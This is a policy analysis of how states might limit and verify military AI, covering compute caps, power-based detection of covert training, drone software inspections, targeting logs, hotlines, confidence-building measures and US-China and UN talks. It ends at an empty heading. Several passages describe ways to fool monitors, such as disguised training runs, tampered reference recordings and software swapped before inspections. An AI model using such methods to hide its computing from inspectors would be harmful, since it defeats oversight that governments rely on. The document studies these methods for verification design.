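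Biological weapons pose much the same problem for inspectors as AI, because the permitted and forbidden activities use the same equipment. The Soviet Union used this overlap to hide its weapons programme behind medical research. Biological weapons and AI differ more in their value to an army. Disease acts slowly and may infect the attacker's own troops, which made it easier for the United States to give up biological weapons in 1969. AI helps an army find targets, repair trucks and read intercepted messages, so states have less reason to want a ban.

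Cyber weapons are closest to AI in how little an inspector can see and how quickly an owner can alter them. But showing a cyber weapon to an inspector can make it useless, because the other side will repair the flaw it exploits. A drone still works after an inspection, although an enemy that has studied its software may learn to fool it. AI also depends more on physical equipment, since a drone needs an airframe and a large model needs thousands of chips.

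The naval comparison applies only to that physical equipment. A treaty could limit the number of uncrewed warships much as the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, but inspectors could not tell from counting ships whether a person had to approve each shot.

Motor vehicles are perhaps a better guide than any of the weapons in the table. Vaynman and Volpe place them in the dead zone, and states have never agreed to limit military trucks. But armoured vehicles are easy to distinguish from civilian ones, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks and admitted inspectors to count them. Governments were able to limit one military use of the engine without restricting engines themselves. The same approach to AI would need something that inspectors can recognise as easily as a tank's armour and gun.

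### Why some earlier bans held

CNAS surveyed past bans and limits on weapons, asking whether states wanted each one and whether they could keep it. States weigh a weapon's military value against the harm it does, including the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and its effect on stability. Whether a limit can last depends on how clear it is, whether armies can obey it, whether states can see what others are doing, and how many states must take part.

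Military value usually matters most in whether states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon can replace them. Gas is still useful, if only because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing. Most armies have avoided it anyway, partly out of revulsion and partly because the enemy could retaliate with gas. Syria's government did not face that risk when it used gas against people who could not retaliate in kind.

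Precise wording can create loopholes. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and Germany later released gas from canisters instead. Complicated rules have worked mainly between two countries in peacetime, as in the Soviet-American missile treaties. Whether a limit was legally binding seems to have made little difference. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement set up in 1985 to restrict exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons, has outlasted several binding treaties.

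Many limits also lasted without inspectors, as long as each side could somehow see what the other was doing. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, adds that the most durable verification arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. That fits the INF Treaty, since satellites could not keep track of mobile missiles. It may also give some hope for AI, because states that cannot see each other's software need inspections more.

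Military AI does badly on most of these tests. It is valuable and many countries can make it. CNAS compares giving up all AI today with giving up industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. States did try to limit particular industrial products, such as submarines and bombers, but CNAS points out that these rules failed because of how armies fought, not because submarines were hard to define. The framework explains old bans better than it predicts new ones, because it is hard to judge how much states valued a weapon without looking at whether they gave it up.

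### Large training runs and data centres

A treaty could cap the amount of computing that goes into any one AI model, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not need to know whether that purpose was military. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The drawback is that civilian companies would also have to obey the cap.

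The main sites would be fairly easy to find. According to the notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could also track where the chips go. In 2020 the United States was able to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories there used American equipment.

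It is harder to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors could rely on security features built into the chips, taps that record data passing between them, or sensors that measure things like power use. They could also use whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying. The methods that rely on people could begin soon, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress, because many of the devices do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

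Power sensors have made the most visible progress. In a laboratory test described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering queries, the only activities its operator had declared. A program then learned what these recordings looked like, without any examples of forbidden work, and raised an alarm at anything different.

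Kimpson then trained a small model on the chip, disguising the training in five ways. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. On the final test day, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity.

The results are impressive for one chip, but they do not show that the method would work in a data centre. If 10,000 separately monitored chips each produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would face about 1,100 an hour. The disguises were also fixed in advance, whereas a real operator would adjust them after learning how the detector worked.

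The reference recordings that set the detector's alarm threshold are the weakest point. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the detector completely missed one well-hidden type of training. It still raised no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have seen nothing wrong. Inspectors would have to watch the chip while making the recordings, and later test the detector with hidden training of their own.

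In earlier experiments, programs learned from examples to recognise AI training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished it from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. One way of disguising the training reduced their detection rate to between 48 and 88 per cent, but a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

A power meter on a whole building would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

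Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the program. It varied the work in each cycle as much as possible, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings. Over a day, however, the program still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs, and in small experiments training with this disguise needed roughly two to nearly four times as much computing. The power readings were simulated. Real buildings contain other machines with regular cycles, and some of these could trigger false alarms.

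*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, calculates the maximum amount of hidden computing that a given power reading would allow. Kimpson notes that this limit is much lower if inspectors can rerun the declared work themselves.

This research partly answers an objection in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on AI that could match people at most tasks. The paper argues that nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation. Training does leave a trace in the power supply, but inspectors cannot tell from a power meter whether a company is training a model to forecast the weather or to find enemy tanks. Limits on the size of a training run therefore look easier to verify than limits on its purpose.

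To check the purpose, inspectors would have to look at the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The tap would record a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later ask for the original data, check it against the code and examine it in a secure facility, without the rival government seeing it. This is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in months.

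Deeper inspections put more secrets at risk. A power meter reveals how busy a data center is, but access to the chips could let a spy steal a model that cost billions of dollars, or read the files of every customer who shares the machines. If the armed forces rent space in the same building, inspectors might also learn about weapons outside the agreement. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes monitoring that covers only military AI development, but this would not remove the problem, because inspectors would first have to establish which computing was military.

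A cap on training also does little about existing models. The software that guides a small drone may need only a few chips to train, far below any limit Baker and colleagues have in mind.

### Fielded weapons

Suppose South owns 500 drones of the same model. With program A, a drone fires only after an operator approves the target. With program B, it chooses a target and fires by itself. A treaty allows only program A, but the drones look identical whichever program they run.

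Suppose an agreement allows South's 500 drones to run program A but not program B, and South secretly loads B onto 100 of them. If inspectors could read the software of 20 drones chosen at random, they would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But South has a day's notice and 20 technicians, who can each change a drone's program in ten minutes. They can put A back on all 100 drones in 50 minutes and restore B the night after the inspectors leave. The chance of detection then falls almost to zero, even if the inspectors examine all 500 drones.

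Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked similar. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a radiation detector to tell the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. A crew could not change that reading with a software update. Drones running different software give off no comparable signal.

North and South could try to slow the change. CNAS mentions building the permitted code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. Suppose that removing the approval step now means replacing a circuit, which takes three hours per drone. Twenty technicians would need 75 hours to convert all 500, or more than nine working days. Frequent surprise inspections would then have a good chance of catching them partway through. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a slower conversion makes the forbidden drone easier to distinguish.

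South might still object that inspectors would learn how its drones work. CSET's *AI Verification* (2021) proposes reducing this risk by having inspectors examine only the subsystems that control the use of force, to confirm that AI cannot operate them. For South's drones, inspectors would check that the firing circuit responds only to an operator's signal. They would not need to read the navigation or image-recognition software, but they would have to be sure that the drone's own computer could not imitate that signal.

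A device could also monitor the software continuously and report any change. It would catch the overnight update, but CNAS warns that it could also cause a crisis. If South improved its navigation software while both sides feared that war was about to start, North might take the alarm as proof that South had broken the agreement.

North and South could instead limit all armed drones, whatever software the drones run. North can count large drones from the air, and if the limit is 500, an inspector who finds a 501st can report a violation without opening it. Small armed drones are harder to limit because soldiers can attach a grenade to a commercial drone in minutes. Armies would also have to give up drones that wait for human approval before attacking, even though many people consider those drones acceptable.

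States can check compliance with rules about behaviour without inspecting the weapon. CNAS suggests, for example, that states could agree on how close an uncrewed warship may come to other vessels. Other navies could see a violation without knowing how the ship's software had caused it. Such a rule would help to prevent collisions, but a ship that followed it in peacetime might run a different program in war.

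Each of these checks has to keep working once a war starts. If an enemy jammed South's radio links, drones running A would be useless, so South would have a strong reason to switch to B just when the limit mattered most. North could reasonably assume that an inspected drone might become fully autonomous within hours or days. The agreement would then be useful mainly for the warning it gave and the accidents it prevented before a war.

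### Targeting software

A program that suggests targets to an officer is harder to check than a drone because it has no hardware of its own. It runs on ordinary servers, and much of its code may come from civilian software for sorting images or analysing phone records. Of the types of military AI, this one best fits the "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widely used in civilian life and its military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones.

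States could agree that a person must approve every target, that the person must have a minimum time to decide, or that the program may not use certain kinds of data to select people. Evidence that an army was complying would have to come from its records. Help Net Security describes a possible starting point in which states agree which parts of a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), code, training data and logs to share, with protections so that no state has to hand over everything.

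The logs would be the most useful of these. If they recorded each suggestion and each approval, an inspector could see whether officers typically spent five minutes or twenty seconds on a target. But the army that keeps the logs can falsify them. It could in principle deposit a hash of each day's records with a neutral body, which would reveal any later change, but it could still write false records in the first place or use a second, undeclared system.

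The logs would also contain some of the army's most closely guarded secrets. A list of suggested targets shows what an army knows about its enemy, and the data behind it may identify an informant or reveal which telephones the army can intercept. North would learn a lot from South's records even if South had obeyed every rule. An army might let a neutral body investigate after a war, when most of this information had lost its value, but it would be unlikely to let its enemy inspect the logs during one.

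### Links to nuclear command

Governments could promise that only people will decide to launch nuclear weapons, while still letting AI sort satellite images or schedule repairs, but it would be hard to separate the launch decision from AI's other uses. Fujimoto and Benz report that an American plan to link the armed forces' sensors and commanders would use AI to help interpret incoming information, and that it also provides for integrating nuclear command and communications. A president might make the final decision alone but still rely on a warning that software had filtered and ranked.

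According to CNAS, a rival probably could not tell whether a state was keeping such a promise. Satellites can be used to count launchers, but not to see how a warning reaches the president. An inspection that traced the warning's path would reveal who can authorise a launch, how the order travels and which links an attacker would need to cut. No state is likely to show that to the country whose missiles it fears, so the trade-off between transparency and security is probably more severe here than for any other use of military AI.

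In other respects this limit looks more promising. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has reason, whatever the others do, not to let a faulty program start a war. A government that would keep people in charge anyway has less need to verify that its rivals are doing the same.

That reasoning is weaker for a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders even if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. A state with similar fears might see automation as a way to guarantee retaliation, and its rivals could not reliably find out how much it had automated.

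## Whether confidence-building measures would work for military AI

A government can agree with a rival on whom to call if a warning system goes wrong, even if it cannot find out how far the rival has automated its nuclear forces. Governments use confidence-building measures like this to prevent wars that start by accident or misunderstanding, which even hostile states usually want to avoid.

Confidence-building measures require less initial trust than limits on weapons do. In the earlier example of a drone limit without monitoring, North gained 10 if South complied and lost 12 if South cheated, so North could expect to gain only if it put the chance of compliance above about 55 per cent. Suppose the two states only exchange notices of large drone flights. North would gain 1 from fewer false alarms if South's notices were honest, and lose 0.1 by revealing its own plans if they were dishonest.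 North could then expect to gain if it put the chance of honesty above about 9 per cent. But a hostile state could also easily take such a low-risk step, so taking it reveals little about a state's motives.

### What a notice tells a rival

Suppose that in a tense year South holds 20 large drone exercises and has a 10 per cent chance of also launching an attack, which would at first look like an exercise from across the border. Any one large drone flight then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being the attack. South promises to announce its exercises a week ahead, but forgets to announce one in twenty. How much North learns from an announcement, or from the lack of one, depends on whether South would announce a real attack as an exercise.

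| Chance that South would disguise an attack as an announced exercise | Chance that an announced flight is an attack | Chance that an unannounced flight is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.26% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 0.52% | 0% |

In the top row, North can ignore 19 of the 20 exercises, but the one that South forgot to announce is much more alarming than before. In the bottom row, an announcement does not reassure North. Long notice periods give North time to prepare, and inspections let it send observers. Both make an announcement more believable because they give South less reason to disguise an attack as an exercise.

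### A step towards limits or a substitute for them

Governments disagree about whether confidence-building measures lead to limits on weapons or replace them. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas finds that states' views on the measures follow their positions on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty, including the Non-Aligned Movement, insist that the measures must not replace one. Türkiye wants to start with the measures and create better conditions for later steps. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty could not do what the measures do, but added that the measures did not rule out a treaty.

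Confidence-building measures could make a state either less or more likely to agree to an arms limit. Suppose a limit on drones would be worth 10 to North, and the burden of negotiating it and winning parliament's consent would be 7. If notices and a hotline already provide 4 of the 10, the limit adds only 6, so North drops the idea. If years of exchanging notices also make negotiation easier and reduce the burden to 5, North goes ahead.

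In Europe, states agreed to give notice of large military exercises in 1975, to allow inspections in 1986 and to limit tanks in 1990. This sequence seems to support the view that modest confidence-building measures lead to stronger agreements, but Soviet policy changed completely in those years, and the limits might have followed without the notices. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging voluntary declarations in 1987 and still have no inspectors. The declarations are probably not why, since the United States had other reasons for rejecting an inspection system in 2001.

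### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line. It carried text rather than speech so that each leader could write in his own language and nobody had to interpret in a hurry. Puscas describes it as a telegraph circuit with a radio link alongside.

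The hotline was most useful when one side was about to do something the other might misread. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were there to help the ship. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft and had reason to worry, though we cannot know what they would have concluded without the message.

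A hotline can also carry false messages. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter did not believe him, and his opinion of Soviet leaders worsened.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 because their warships had often shadowed each other at close range. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement told crews to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal before manoeuvring nearby, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships. Each government was to give three to five days' notice of any action on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints.

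The American navy counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Détente cannot easily explain the drop, because relations were very bad by then. The annual meetings may have helped, since they let officers settle complaints without involving politicians. The agreement was less useful against deliberate acts. In 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American ships sent to assert a right to pass through Soviet waters in the Black Sea. The crews on both sides knew what they were doing, and their governments disagreed about the law.

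### Notices and inspections in Europe

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce large exercises. Later documents made the rules stricter.

| Agreement | Notice | Exercises that required notice | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | 21 days | More than 25,000 troops | Observers, if the host chose to invite them |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 42 days | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Compulsory invitations to observers from 17,000 troops, and inspections |
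| Vienna Document, as revised in 1992 | 42 days | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | Observers from 13,000 troops, inspections, and visits to check yearly data on forces |

The Helsinki rules were weak where they mattered most. In September 1981, while the Solidarity trade union was putting pressure on the Polish government, the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise near Poland but did not say how many troops would take part. Other states could complain but had no right to inspect the exercise.

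Under the Stockholm Document, a state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and the host had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year. Sergei Akhromeyev, the general who had objected to inspections in the Politburo, went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept them. American inspectors first watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

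The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and revised several times, added a yearly exchange of military data. It also let a state ask about any unusual military activity and expect a reply within 48 hours. The 1999 version allowed each country only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops every three years.

It is hard to say how much these rules reduced the risk of war, because the Cold War was ending as the stronger ones came into force, and armies would have held fewer large exercises anyway. But the inspections let Western officers see Soviet forces first-hand, and made it harder to prepare an invasion under cover of an exercise.

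### The decay of the European measures

Russia began to weaken the Vienna Document's rules by using their exceptions. The document did not require advance notice of exercises that began without warning to the troops involved. In February 2014 Russia called a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared that 12,700 troops would take part in the Zapad exercise, just below the level at which they had to invite observers. NATO governments believed the real number was several times higher.

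In February 2022, Ukraine used the 48-hour rule to ask Moscow to explain the movements of the Russian forces massed around Ukraine. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. Because of the rule, Russia's silence was a breach of a promise, but by then satellite pictures and American intelligence were much better evidence of its intentions. After the invasion, Russia stopped taking part in the yearly data exchange.

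The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe went further than these measures. It limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each and also capped their artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, and inspectors checked the work. The limits were based on two alliances, but the Warsaw Pact soon dissolved. Members agreed on a new version in 1999, but NATO countries said they would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended their participation.

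The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft at 72 hours' notice. Any member could buy copies of the photographs, which helped countries without their own satellites. Members flew more than 1,500 of these flights. Russia later restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and the United States cited these restrictions when it left the treaty, a year before Russia did.

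Most of these arrangements worked for a decade or more under governments that no longer expected to fight each other, but they offered little protection against a government that had decided on war. This suggests that similar measures for military AI could prevent accidents between wary rivals but would not stop a planned attack.

### Proposals for AI

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, uses the rules at sea as one of its models. It proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, which would set rules for how those systems should behave near other forces. States could also mark autonomous craft recognisably and agree to keep them out of certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre want governments to promise to keep every nuclear launch under human control and not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

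Other measures on their list concern testing. An army that fears falling behind may field a system before testing it properly, and its rivals may then hurry too. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. If North and South each described how they tested their systems, neither would have to assume the other was skimping on tests. The measure would do little to restrain a government that considered speed worth the risk.

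A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab looked at foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Participants suggested hotlines, sharing information about incidents, publishing descriptions of models, and marking the origin of AI-generated content. They also proposed joint exercises to find a model's weaknesses, and sharing data and tests. Most of these measures depend on companies rather than armies. A company can publish a model's known faults, but it cannot do so on behalf of an air force that has modified the model for its own use.

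Puscas sorts measures into three types according to what they ask states to do.

| Type | Earlier example | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yearly declarations about biological laboratories | Publishing how an army checks that a new AI weapon is lawful |
| Cooperation | Named contacts for cyber incidents | Regular talks between officers about situations that could escalate |
| Constraint | The Vienna Document's cap on very large exercises | A promise not to use AI for a particular task |

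States have agreed to constraints less often than to other types of confidence-building measures, and mostly between two countries or within one region. They agreed on measures for outer space without ever defining a space weapon, which suggests that talks on AI could begin without an agreed definition of AI, though some worry that they cannot.

### What states said they would accept

In late May 2024 UNIDIR invited delegates from every regional group of the United Nations to a closed workshop and asked them to score 16 options from 1 to 4 on both acceptability (whether governments would agree to them) and impact. The table gives the average scores for seven of the options.

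| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
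| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates most favoured a measure that a government can take alone and that gives its rivals little information. They expected the most benefit from agreed principles for dangerous uses, which might prohibit some of those uses, but thought governments somewhat less likely to accept such principles. They rated military talks highly for both benefit and likelihood of acceptance. They may have given new bodies low ratings more out of tiredness than opposition, since small delegations already struggle to attend every meeting.

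Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are too small to support strong conclusions. Puscas presents the results as illustrative and accepts that a larger group might have answered differently. The survey also averaged everyone's answers, but for an incident in the South China Sea, the opinions of the US and Chinese governments matter far more than the average of all regions.

### A collision between two uncrewed boats

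Suppose at 02:10 an uncrewed patrol boat from South hits an uncrewed survey boat from North, in a strait that both countries claim. North's boat stops transmitting. Its last picture shows South's boat turning towards it at speed. In fact, South's boat was avoiding a fishing net, and nobody in either country had ordered an attack. The next table shows what each side would learn from the proposed measures.

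| Measure | When | What North learns | What South learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | Five days before | South will test uncrewed boats in the strait that week | North will be surveying the same waters |
| Markings | 02:04 | The approaching boat has no crew | The survey boat has no crew either |
| Minimum distance of 500 metres | 02:08 | South's boat has broken the rule | Its own boat is too close, and an operator should take over |
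| Incident channel | 02:40 | South denies ordering an attack and has recalled its other boats | North has lost contact with its boat and is not retaliating |
| Exchange of logs | A week later | South's boat turned to avoid a net, if the log is genuine | What North's boat did in the last two minutes |
| Yearly review | Months later | South has changed the steering program | North will survey farther from the fishing grounds |

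Without any of these measures, North's duty officer sees only that a boat is missing and that the situation looks like an attack. The notice and the markings give the officer an innocent explanation to consider before anyone calls.

However, the incident channel is only as fast as the people using it. If North has armed boats nearby that automatically fire on any craft that rams a North boat, they might fire within ten seconds, and South's call would come half an hour too late. The most useful rule may therefore be one that both sides program into their boats in advance, for example that every uncrewed boat stops and withdraws after a collision.

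A crewed ship would have had more discretion. CNAS gives the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A captain can interpret that order, whereas an autonomous boat follows its program even in a situation nobody foresaw. Its operators may not know why it turned. When North calls at 02:40, South might truthfully say it has no idea, and North could easily take that for a lie.

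States have already dealt with incidents of this sort. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the ship that launched it was trying to recover it. China returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, according to the United States, and the drone crashed. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. Nobody died in either case, which probably made it easier for the governments to stay calm. The fact that the drones had no crew may also have made it easier to take the risk.

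Uncrewed craft could make incidents more common even if the rules work. The American navy counted about 60 per cent fewer serious incidents after the 1972 agreement. If cheap uncrewed boats made encounters five times as frequent, 100 incidents a year would become 500 without rules, and 200 with rules that prevented 60 per cent of them.

### Exchanges between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up anything it was known to want or offered a way to verify compliance. But the statement was new for China, which had not joined a similar promise by the United States, Britain and France in 2022.

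The next formal steps came through trade negotiations. In September 2026, China and the United States discussed AI as part of their eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this as their first dialogue on the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House promised another exchange "by November" and Beijing promised one "in November". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

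In early November, Bessent said that the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The announcements left its basic design open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end". A stolen model, a hacked power station and a collision at sea would each call for different people. So far, trade and finance officials run the dialogue, and they would be little help to a naval officer during an incident at sea.

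Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In principle, this goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said only that the countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", and he might have meant civilian AI as much as weapons.

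Even Bessent's version of the promise would permit a great deal. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation. If approving the operation is enough, a general could authorise an offensive in the morning and let thousands of drones choose their own targets all day.

On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the exchange due that month as upcoming. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides had set it for 27 November. No account of its results has been found.

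### False assurance and lost secrets

A measure can do harm if it makes a government feel safer than it is. After Shenzhen, an American official might assume that Chinese commanders will approve every important decision, and plan accordingly. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor this. The biological declarations show the danger, because the Soviet Union took part in them in the late 1980s while hiding the world's largest biological weapons programme.

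Declarations can also mislead by mistake. Puscas reports that few states regularly submit declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, mostly because they do not want to, and that some declarations contain errors due to lack of time or poor coordination between ministries. Other states can mistake these errors for concealment. This would happen often with AI, because a description of an army's software could be out of date within weeks.

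Even an accurate notice helps only if it reaches the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea.

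Given these problems, states should treat a notice or a promise as one piece of evidence and keep monitoring what the other side does. Military exercises are easier to monitor than AI, because a satellite can show whether 9,000 troops have gone home but not whether an officer read a list of targets before approving it.

Sharing information also gives an opponent something to exploit. If North knows that South's boats always stop after a collision, North can disable a patrol by bumping it with a cheap boat. If South explains how it tests its image-recognition software, North may work out which conditions South has not tested. The states could reduce this risk by limiting any agreement on how their boats behave to peacetime, and by disclosing who approves a test but not the results. Much of what prevents a collision, such as markings and passing distances, is visible to the other side anyway.

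### Unanswered calls

A hotline only helps if the other side answers. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats could not reach Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In April 2023, North Korea stopped answering its hotlines with South Korea.

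Officials may be waiting for instructions, or a government may want to show its anger. Chinese officials have also objected to the idea behind such arrangements, comparing them to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. In their view, American ships and aircraft should stay away from China's coast, and rules that make close encounters safer encourage more of them. The objection has some force, because a navy that thinks collisions are manageable may well sail closer. But it assumes that the United States, which had patrolled near China for decades without such rules, would otherwise withdraw.

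Other hotlines have worked in worse conditions. In May 2025, after four days of air strikes and drone attacks, senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed over their hotline to stop firing. Their staffs had used it routinely for years, in peace as well as in crises. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the United States and China also need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. The operators of the line between Washington and Moscow have long sent each other a test message every hour, so each side knows that someone is there.

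## What talks between governments on military AI have produced

Diplomats have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose consensus rule lets any of its 128 members block a decision. Supporters of the rule think it keeps states that mistrust each other talking until they slowly reach agreement. Critics think it lets the most reluctant state limit what the others can agree to.

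Both could be right. Suppose the strength of an agreement runs from 0 (no agreement) to 10 (a strict and binding treaty). Most states want 9, but one military power wants 2 and prefers whatever is closer to it. That power would accept anything up to 4, which is as far from 2 as no agreement is, so the other 127 states can get at most 4 by consensus. A majority vote could produce a 9, but the reluctant power would not join. On this reasoning, a consensus forum makes progress only if the talks change what the reluctant power wants. If it came to prefer 3, it would accept anything up to 6.

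### From the first meetings to 2023

The United Nations first took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had warned that these weapons might attack civilians. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) then held three informal meetings of experts and in 2016 set up a standing group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

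Even mild wording was hard to agree on. At one of the earlier sessions, Russian and American delegates objected to calling human control a critical issue, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

At the review conference of December 2021, campaigners and many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but members could not agree to that. They instead asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a mandate that Stop Killer Robots called ambiguous. UN (2022) records that members allowed ten days of meetings for this work. When the experts met in March 2022, Russia had just invaded Ukraine. Público's *O futuro da guerra pode ser muito mais terrível* (2022) reports that the Russian delegate complained that visa restrictions had kept some of his team away and asked to cancel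 the meeting, and that a Ukrainian diplomat accused him of blackmail.

In 2023 members gave the experts the new task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. This was the group's first three-year mandate, as its Dutch chair explained in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Members hoped for a result before the end of 2025, but the experts finished in September 2026.

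### The September 2026 text

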